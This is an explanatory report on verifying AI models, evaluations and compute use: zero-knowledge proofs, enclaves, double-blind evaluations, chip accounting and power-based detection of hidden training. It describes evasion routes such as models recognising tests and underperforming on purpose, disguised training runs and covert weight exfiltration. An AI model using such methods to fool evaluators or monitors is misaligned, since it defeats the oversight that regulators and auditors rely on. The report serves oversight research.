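*IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove, on randomly chosen requests, how far its reply departs from what the full-precision model would give. The check allows some deviation, so the provider doesn't have to reproduce its original arithmetic exactly.

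### Strength and price

Customers can also run a check without the provider's help by comparing the service's replies with text from a reference copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77.4 per cent, using an average of ten replies per prompt. If the weights are closed, customers can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones. This may show that something changed, but not whether the original model was the right one.

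| Method | Reported price | Access to weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | 70 to 95 times the chip time (FlashProve) | Weights stay secret | Provider must serve an integer version |
| Attestation | Usually 1 to 27 per cent slower | Weights stay secret | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Sampled proof | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to verify | Proof reveals some weights | Small forgeries |
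| Activation fingerprint | About 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC, plus one pass by the verifier | Verifier needs them | Text written by another model |
| DiFR on tokens | One pass by the verifier | Verifier needs them | Small changes on mixed hardware |
| Text comparison | Under 16 cents in charges for 200 requests (*API-TAIL*) | Verifier needs a reference copy | Occasional substitution |

Attestation establishes which model is running only if the attested program hashes the weights when it loads them and includes that hash in its report. Attestation with this hash is probably the most practical choice for a closed model whose customers trust the chip maker.

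### A provider that swaps 5 per cent of replies

A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls "dilution". If it does this with 5 per cent of requests, and the verifier checks 100 random replies without ever making a mistake, the provider escapes with probability

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent.

If each check also has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest reply, an honest provider has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag in 100 checks, so the verifier can't treat a single flag as proof of cheating. If the verifier waits for four or more flags, it accuses an honest provider about 2 per cent of the time, but the cheat's chance of escaping rises from 0.6 to about 15 per cent. More checks reduce both risks. With 300 checks and a threshold of eight flags, the verifier would accuse an honest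 provider about 1 per cent of the time and miss the cheat about 0.3 per cent of the time.

This assumes that the verifier can judge each reply separately. A reply of 300 tokens is usually long enough for DiFR to detect 4-bit weights, but not the smaller changes in its tests. Combining 100 replies would provide more tokens, but if 95 come from the claimed model, the average gap shrinks about twentyfold. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while flagging honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

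All these calculations also assume the provider can't recognise a check. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. Auditors can prevent this by choosing which replies to check only after the provider has sent them.

### Same weights, different system

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used DiFR to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services diverged further. Two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older system prompt and an older format for marking conversation turns. This probably explains much of the difference, so both may have been running the right weights.

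A model identity check would not show a regulator whether customers use the same system that was tested for safety. The evaluator may have tested the model with a strict system prompt and no internet access, while the provider lets the same weights run code and send emails. Both systems would pass the check, because search results and other tool outputs reach the model as ordinary input text. The provider could commit to its system prompt and prove that every checked request began with it. It would need separate evidence about the tools, such as an attestation report on the software around the model.

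A match also does not show whether the model is safe. If a developer trained a dangerous model and committed to its weights, every reply from that model would pass. Wang states that NanoZK does not cover poisoned training data or inputs designed to mislead the model.

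## Checking evaluation results

A developer can prove that a model with a certain hash scored 82 on a safety test and still mislead the verifier, for example by training the model on the test questions first.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early way to prove evaluation results with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the developer. The developer proves the model's output for each item in a test set and packages the proofs into a certificate of the overall score. The weights stay private, but the test inputs are public, so a model that had memorised the answers would also earn a valid certificate.

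Leaked test questions are a common problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. It also cites other research that found that leaks raise scores more in larger models.

### Why the questions have to come last

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT prevents this with an approach called commit-then-challenge. The auditor sets the scoring rule, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the questions on which the developer must prove its score.

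If the auditor revealed the questions before the commitment, the developer could fine-tune the model on them and then commit to the fine-tuned model. The proof would still be valid, because the committed model does get the reported score.

The scoring rule has to be fixed before the test is run because small choices can change the score considerably. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama 3.1 8B questions from the MMLU knowledge test. It got 51.4 per cent right, or 57.4 per cent if they left out replies their software couldn't interpret. A developer that could choose between these rules afterwards would gain six percentage points without changing the model.

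The developer could also enter many models and report only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer. If 27 models each had a 70 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, the luckiest would score about 79 on a test of 100 questions. The auditor should therefore accept only one commitment for each set of questions, and publish failures as well as passes.

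The auditor has to keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to a model. If the auditor takes them from a published collection, the developer can train on the whole collection before committing. The developer sees the questions after committing, so the auditor can't use them again for a later model. Good questions about biology or hacking may take experts a long time to write, so using them only once could cost the auditor more than the proof costs the developer.

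### What zkLLMPoT scores, and how long it takes

zkLLMPoT bases its scores on the probabilities that the model assigns to text supplied by the auditor. For a multiple-choice question, the auditor can measure the model's loss on the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.22 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent, and 1.39 if it gives it 25 per cent. A safety rule could measure the loss on refusals of dangerous requests, and a fairness rule could compare losses on texts about two groups of people.

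The auditor has to decide what loss is good enough, which Liang and colleagues say requires a separate set of examples for each new task. A good score on one kind of text is also weak evidence of a good score on another. They cite research in which extra training improved models' predictions of specialist text but raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

The timings are for challenges of 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text, on one A100. For the operations that zkLLMPoT covers, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second. At 13 billion weights, 1,000 such questions would take

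1,000 × 131 = 131,000 seconds,

or about 36 hours on one card. The questions don't depend on each other, so 36 cards could finish in about an hour. The developer would also spend about half an hour committing to the weights, but only once per model.

A complete audit would probably take longer than 131 seconds. As with the smaller models, that figure is a sum of separate timings, some of which Liang and colleagues estimated from tests at other sizes. They give commitment times only for the weights, so the total may leave out the time for the new commitments that each question requires.

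FlashProve would take under three hours for 1,000 longer questions put to a much larger model, and the auditor could use it following the same steps in the same order.

### Evaluations inside a TEE

With a TEE, the developer never has to see the evaluator's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluations need to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's.

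In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer loads encrypted weights into the TEE, and the auditor loads encrypted questions and test code. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and publishes it in a public log. Customers can later ask for evidence that their replies come from the model that was tested.

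The prototype ran on Amazon's CPU enclaves, which were slow and had little memory. Schnabl and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits to make it fit. The model processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the difference comes from using CPUs, and protected GPUs have since greatly reduced it.

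The rounded model got 51.4 per cent of the MMLU questions right, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version. Rounding may not explain the whole gap, because the 16-bit version, which ran on a GPU, could also handle longer texts. The rounded model's score ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent across three machines because its output was partly random. If a test measures a dangerous ability, auditing a rounded copy could make the full model look safer than it is.

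### Who saw what in two joint trials

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, is the participants' account of the test. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a larger trial at Google DeepMind. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

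| | 2024 test | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for a private Anthropic model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a private Google model |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, standing in for the institute's private data | Unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons and from the Singapore institute |
| What the developer saw | The evaluation code and made-up sample data | Neither the prompts nor the replies |
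| What the evaluator saw | The evaluation code, the model's architecture and a made-up sample model | The replies, but not the weights or all of Google's code |
| Who received the results | The researcher who started the evaluation | The evaluators |

The 2024 test used GPT-2 and CAMEL-bio, which are both public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' confidential material. Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

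The 2026 pilot used real secret prompts, which AVERI drew from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted the replies and graded them, but Trask and colleagues' report on the pilot, written mostly by staff of Google and OpenMined, gives no scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe the model is.

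AVERI also had to trust Google more than planned. Under the design, each side could hide parts of its code only if those parts used functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this rule would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to let some of Google's code run without inspection.

Google also ran the cloud service and the system that signed and checked the attestation reports. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they couldn't build an identical file from it. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against its users, and in this pilot the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested.

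An evaluator could avoid this by renting machines from another cloud company, but then Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. A smaller independent provider might suit both sides better if it had enough protected GPUs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100. The largest models would need a protected cluster, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tested one.

They now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, and computing costs as a minor one. More experience should help with the paperwork. NIST, the US standards agency, is also planning evaluations with OpenMined's software.

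### Why a proved score is not a proved capability

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model solves 80 per cent of problems it has never seen, it can clearly solve problems of that kind. If it solves 5 per cent, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out. Researchers use the term elicitation for bringing out a model's abilities in testing.

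Schnabl and colleagues, for example, found that the 16-bit Llama model scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU when the prompt contained only the question. Its published score, with five worked examples in the prompt, is 66.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to the prompting.

The number of attempts matters too. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Someone worried about hackers would care a great deal about this, because hackers can keep trying until something works.

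A developer that wants to show its model is harmless has little reason to look for the best prompt or allow 50 attempts, and its proof would be valid even if the test was weak. The auditor can include the prompt, the number of attempts and the available tools in the scoring rule, but it has to choose them before seeing how the model responds. Good elicitation usually takes several rounds of trial and adjustment, which is hard to do when the test is fixed in advance. The auditor could experiment on the committed model first and keep a separate set of questions for the final score.

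### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave better when a situation looks like a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10 per cent of risky requests in ordinary use. If it recognises 80 per cent of test questions and always behaves well on those, its measured rate will be 2 per cent. A zero-knowledge proof of the 2 per cent result would be valid, but it would not reveal the 10 per cent rate in ordinary use.

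Commit-then-challenge doesn't prevent a model from recognizing tests, because that requires only a general idea of what tests tend to look like, which the model can learn before the developer commits to the weights. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't prevent it either, since the model still has to read them. Evaluators can make their questions look more like ordinary requests, but a request for help with a nerve agent will still look somewhat like a test.

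Privacy can make a model's deliberate underperformance harder to notice. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about this behavior comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. If a TEE releases only an overall score, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, nobody can read that reasoning. The test code could search it for remarks about being tested, but would find only the kinds of remark its programmers had anticipated. Giving the evaluator the full replies, as in Google's pilot, is safer in this respect, but the developer may object if the reasoning reveals how it trained the model.

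### Long tasks with tools

Many of the abilities that worry governments take more than one reply to test. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator may let it spend hours running programs and reading the results. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing evaluation methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher interviewed by NPR, says that each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

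None of the proof systems described so far can cover such a task. If the task takes 200,000 tokens, it is about 390 times as long as a zkLLMPoT challenge. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to length, one attempt by a 13-billion-weight model would take about 14 hours to prove on one card, and 100 attempts about two months. The real time would be much longer, because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the text. Softmax, a part of attention, already accounts for 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for the smaller models at 512 tokens.

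A faster proof would still cover only the model's computation, not the tools the model uses. It could show that the model wrote a certain command after reading a certain error message, but not that a real computer produced the message. A developer could make its model look incapable by feeding it false error messages.

A TEE handles this better, because the evaluator can put a simulated network inside the protected area along with the model and include the network's software in the attestation. The result would apply only to the simulated network, however. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. A task that needs the real internet is harder to protect, since the model's web searches could reveal the evaluator's questions.

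### What evaluators see with deeper access

Independent evaluators can reduce these problems if the developer lets them examine the model more closely. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators require and receive direct access to the weights for some high-stakes tests. Evaluators usually get this access only when they have a close relationship with the developer, for instance as its employees.

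An evaluator with the model's weights can read its activations. It can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the activations that occur when the model treats a prompt as a test. It can then change those activations while the model runs, a technique called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes. If suppressing them raised the rate of harmful replies from 2 to 9 per cent, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt the original score. It would also have to try random changes of the same size for comparison, because steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to test recognition.

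Access to the weights also lets the evaluator compute the exact probability of every token. Unusually high probabilities on the test questions would suggest that the model was trained on them. The evaluator can also repeat a test under identical conditions, which is difficult with an online service that changes without notice.

Outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. AVERI's founder and more than 30 other experts have proposed four levels of assurance, described in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 1 roughly matches current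 practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, while level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty.

An evaluator could get deeper access to a model without receiving its weights by sending a probe into a TEE and getting back only the results. Writing the probe requires some knowledge of the model's structure. In the 2024 test, the outside researcher could see the whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined is working on a way for researchers to propose such tests without learning the architecture. Evaluators embedded in a company may be able to see more, including how the company chose which tests to run.

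Deeper access helps less if evaluators can't read a model's reasoning. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models that no longer reason in human-readable text. Evaluators would then have to rely more on probes, and would find it harder to tell whether a model that failed a test lacked the ability or underperformed deliberately.

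## Searching for training runs that nobody declared

An evaluator with full access to one model's weights learns nothing about a second model that the developer trained in secret. Proofs about declared runs don't help either, since a developer that hides a run can send the same valid proofs as one that hides nothing. The verifier has to start from the hardware. A frontier run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a verifier that knows where the chips are and how they were used can work out whether the developer had enough computing capacity left for another run.

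Baker and colleagues split this search into two jobs. The first is to account for everything that the known data centres did, and the second is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules. They consider only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, so their search excludes smaller runs.

### Counting the chips

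Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international agreement to restrict AI training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies are involved in making advanced chips, so their output is comparatively easy to monitor. The basic sum is

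missing chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed.

Even a small share of missing chips matters. If factories have made 5 million AI chips and 0.5 per cent are missing, those 25,000 chips could perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, assuming each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

If governments let them in, inspectors could start almost at once, counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to show whether anyone removed any. Inspectors could instead check roughly where each chip is by having it answer messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from the declared site while the chip worked somewhere else. This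 method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing chip.

Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace missing technology. They judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but inspectors can count chips without it. Brief access to a site's code would also help, because it would give researchers correctly labelled examples of what training and other work look like from outside. The argument is technically sound, but access to data centres is what rival states are least willing to grant, and their report assumes strong political support for an agreement.

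### Accounting for the chips' time

Once the verifier knows how many chips a site has, the operator can keep a register of what each chip did. The verifier tests samples of the register, using the checks for declared runs, and adds up the chip-hours that the register explains. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the site passes.

A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the register accounts for 97 per cent of them, about 26 million are left. At the speed assumed above, those hours would provide about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly as much as Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. A 3 per cent gap at one large site could therefore hide a training run of that size if the operator could use the spare hours together.

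The verifier also has to know how long the declared work should have taken. If an operator declares a job at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed but could have run it at 50 per cent, it could have used a fifth of the declared time for something else. Baker and colleagues list determining a job's best achievable speed and expected power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Recognising training by its power use

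A verifier can also look for signs of training in the chips' power use, without reading any code or data. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips all calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Programs that serve a model to users add and remove requests all the time, so their power use has no such steady rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find this rhythm with a meter on a site's incoming power supply. The operator never has to touch the meter, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips. The rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. A test for one fixed frequency would lose it, so the method uses a technique borrowed from sonar to follow the most likely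 path of the frequency over time. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without such a run. Of the eight ways of disguising training that the researchers tried, the most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of recordings. Over a whole day, however, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, this disguised training took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The extra chip time would also make chip accounting easier.

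None of the power data came from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took most of their model of training from research on electricity grids, but they had to build their own model of inference and choose how much its power use fluctuates. The method detects a rhythm in power use, which other software can also produce.

Measurements taken closer to the chip give more detail but are harder to trust or install. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe on a chip's power cables that separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also cite a method by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that uses the chip's own readings, such as memory use and power, and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. A state that controls the chips could presumably also falsify those readings.

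### Making a site unsuitable for training

Inspectors could instead restrict what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group but a very slow link to everything outside. Text needs only a few bytes per token, so users would hardly notice the slow link. Training across many groups would be very slow, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the model's weights. A full update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second.

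The interconnect limit would have less effect on training methods that exchange small, compressed updates at long intervals. It would also have to be looser at sites that generate video. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments to test the limit on AI chips, since the case for it had so far rested on theoretical calculations.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the same difference between training and inference to let an operator prove that its work is compartmentalized, meaning that it consists of many small, separate jobs. Given fixed weights and code, each job has little input and output and needs little computation. A chatbot conversation fits this description. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes, and anyone with the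 weights can compute the reply from the prompt.

Training does not fit, because each step starts from weights that all the earlier steps have changed. To reproduce a late step from the original weights, the operator would have to process all the training data up to that point. A trillion tokens take about 2 terabytes, a million times as much as the long prompt. The operator could instead start from a saved copy of the changed weights, but that copy would also take at least 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A verifier could therefore set its limits well above what inference needs and still far below what training needs.

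In outline, the operator commits to the weights and code, and a device records commitments to the traffic. The operator then divides the traffic into jobs. The verifier picks some jobs at random, and the operator must reproduce each job's output from its listed input without exceeding the limits on data and computation. The verifier learns how big the jobs are and whether the outputs match, but not what the jobs contain.

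The paper argues that no data centre could pass these checks while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to get past them. If the argument holds, the verifier would not need to read an operator's code to decide whether the operator was training. The claim covers only frontier training. Fine-tuning an add-on of a few megabytes might fit within limits generous enough to allow long documents.

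### Cankaya's system of taps and repeated work

Naci Cankaya of MIRI thinks that a strict agreement needs more detail than totals of compute or the share of chips used for training. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, he proposes records that could identify every single pass through a model, along with when and where it took place. The design separates collecting evidence from judging it:

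1. Taps on the network cables record the traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier gets only signed hashes.
2. The verifier later picks random parts of the record.
3. The operator brings the data for those parts into a sealed room with no outside connection.
4. Computers in the room repeat the declared work, check that it explains the recorded traffic, and release only an answer in an agreed form.

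An undeclared run could still happen inside the site, but its results would have to get out to be of much use elsewhere. If all outgoing traffic must match declared work, a stolen or secretly trained model would be hard to send out unnoticed. People could carry data out by hand, so guards and cameras would also have to monitor everyone who entered or left.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that measures how much hidden information could still leave the site. If the repeated calculation predicts every token exactly, the operator can't hide anything in its choice of tokens. If the verifier has to accept either of two tokens at every position, the operator could hide one bit per token. At a million tokens a second, a one-terabyte model could then leave the site in about 93 days. If only one token in a hundred were uncertain, it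 would take about 25 years.

Small rounding differences between chips therefore matter a lot here. In one of the recent papers covered by MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Cankaya shows that most of these differences come from how an operator sets up its hardware and software. If the operator records that setup, a verifier can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on a different type of chip.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the much busier links inside it would be harder to install. Cankaya's target for the whole system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He calls the system overview a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

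### Hidden sites and the six layers

Taps and meters work only where somebody has installed them. To find an undeclared site, a verifier has to trace missing chips, electricity use or people. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images and grid records could help find it. A building with a few hundred chips would be much harder to spot. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to six main layers of verification.

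| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they do | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work does not add up to the measured total | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
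| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Accounts contradict each other | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking or intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chance that someone reports a secret project can depend heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be only 18 per cent. In practice, they would influence each other, and a government that frightened them could lower everyone's chance of reporting at once. MIRI nevertheless describes legal protection for whistleblowers as an easy first step, because it needs no new technology.

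Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that with several layers, some would catch violations that others missed. If six independent layers each missed half of all violations, about 1.6 per cent would escape all six. The protection available now is weaker than that, because cheats could still evade the three technical layers, and the layers may not be independent, since a government that can keep inspectors out of a building may also be able to silence the people who work there.

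### What makes hidden runs easier

Smuggled chips and chips sold before tracking began make the count less reliable. A verifier can follow new chips from the factory, but it has to reconstruct the history of older ones from sales records and inspections. In a paper that MIRI summarises, Peter Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrict AI if they wait while the hardware spreads. He recommends tracking existing and new chips now.

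Developers can also spread a run over many small sites. Rahman simulated this in another of the MIRI papers, using published experiments. He found that less than $4 billion of hardware, in groups too small for regulators to monitor, could carry out a run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The cost would deter most companies, but not necessarily a state determined to have a frontier model. Rahman suggests chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware as remedies. According to *Beyond Training*, some methods exchange so little data that a single site can appear to be doing ordinary non-AI work. A verifier that inspected only the largest data centres would miss such a run. Scher and Thiergart think that states may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

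Several of these methods depend on telling training from inference, and reinforcement learning blurs the two. Chips at a monitored site could generate answers while chips elsewhere used them to update the weights. The monitored site would not show training's regular pattern of activity, and each answer would look like a small, separate job. The site would need the updated weights to continue, so the verifier could look for frequent weight changes. However, an operator could have innocent reasons for those changes, since companies often update their models.

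Better algorithms would make every gap in the records more serious. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. The 25,000 missing chips could then do in about 12 days what takes them 100 days now. A verifier that kept the same limit would be checking for runs eight times as large as that ability required.

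Harack and colleagues assessed what states can verify, assuming that developers could spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms might improve quickly. Even so, they judged that five years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable, and perhaps a system for detecting AI emergencies. They thought states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify because the devices move around and armies want to keep their uses secret.

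On the assumption that small sites matter, states would have to find them and install monitoring devices there too. The favourable conclusion about data centres therefore depends on an accurate count of the chips.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real violation. The test detects 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest cases. In a million checks:

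- 100 involve violations, and the test flags 99 of them;
- 999,900 are honest, and the test flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are real, so a government that accused a rival after every alarm would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time.

A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both tests would flag the same 98 real violations and 100 honest cases, so about half of the cases flagged twice would be real violations. With a third such test, 99 per cent of the cases flagged by all three would be real, but requiring all three to agree would miss 3 per cent of violations.

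Repeating the same test is less useful than running a different one, because the same cause may produce the same mistake. If a weather model used power in a steady rhythm, a verifier relying on a power meter could mistake it for training every day. The verifier would need a different kind of evidence, such as network records.

The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would face this problem. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The stricter full-day test would produce one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites. If one day in 10,000 at a site involved disguised training, and the test caught 87 per cent of those cases, only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real. Inspectors could still use these alarms to decide where to look next, but the alarms would be far too weak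 to support an accusation.

Hardware errors can also produce a mismatch when an honest operator's calculation is repeated, and an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests that the two sides test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on the stages of an investigation, with more disclosure at each stage.

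The verifier could also raise the threshold for an alarm. A stricter version of the test in the example might detect only 80 per cent of violations but wrongly flag just one honest case in 10,000. About 44 per cent of its alarms would then be real, but 20 in every 100 violations would go undetected instead of one. The choice between the two tests depends on which mistakes a government would rather make, which can't be determined statistically.

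### Seven inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this choice when they began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, in 1958. Distant instruments could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish the smaller ones from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government saw these visits as a chance to spy.

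By early 1963, the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 53 per cent chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better.

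Neither percentage is enough to show whether the treaty would have been worth signing. A 27 per cent chance of exposure might deter a government that feared the consequences, particularly if it needed several tests to gain anything. An American senator who thought that a few secret tests could change the military balance might have considered even a 53 per cent chance too low. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could rely on its own instruments, and left underground tests legal.

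Countries continued to disagree about verifying nuclear test bans after seismology improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows an inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve, so countries vote on whether the evidence is suspicious enough. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it, while supporters thought the treaty's monitoring system was good enough.

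Governments in an AI agreement would have to decide how much unexplained compute to accept. A government worried only about runs far above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might tolerate 3 per cent of a large site's time going unexplained, but one that thought a secret run the size of Llama's could give its rival a lasting advantage would not.

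## Judging what a developer intends

A verifier that could account for every hour of every chip might still not know what the developer was trying to do. People use "intent" to mean three things here. It can mean the purpose of a training run, such as designing vaccines or designing weapons. It can mean the plan for the finished model, such as keeping it inside the company or selling it to an army. Or it can mean a behaviour the developer has deliberately hidden in the weights, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase.

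A hidden behaviour is a property of recorded bits, though it may be impossible to find, but a developer's purpose exists only in people's heads and in what they say and write to each other. A developer can also state its plans honestly today and change them next month.

### Two developers, one computation

Suppose two laboratories each train a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. One wants to prepare vaccines against future variants, and the other wants to make the most dangerous variants. Both use the same public data, code, settings and random seed, and their training is exactly repeatable, so they end up with identical weights.

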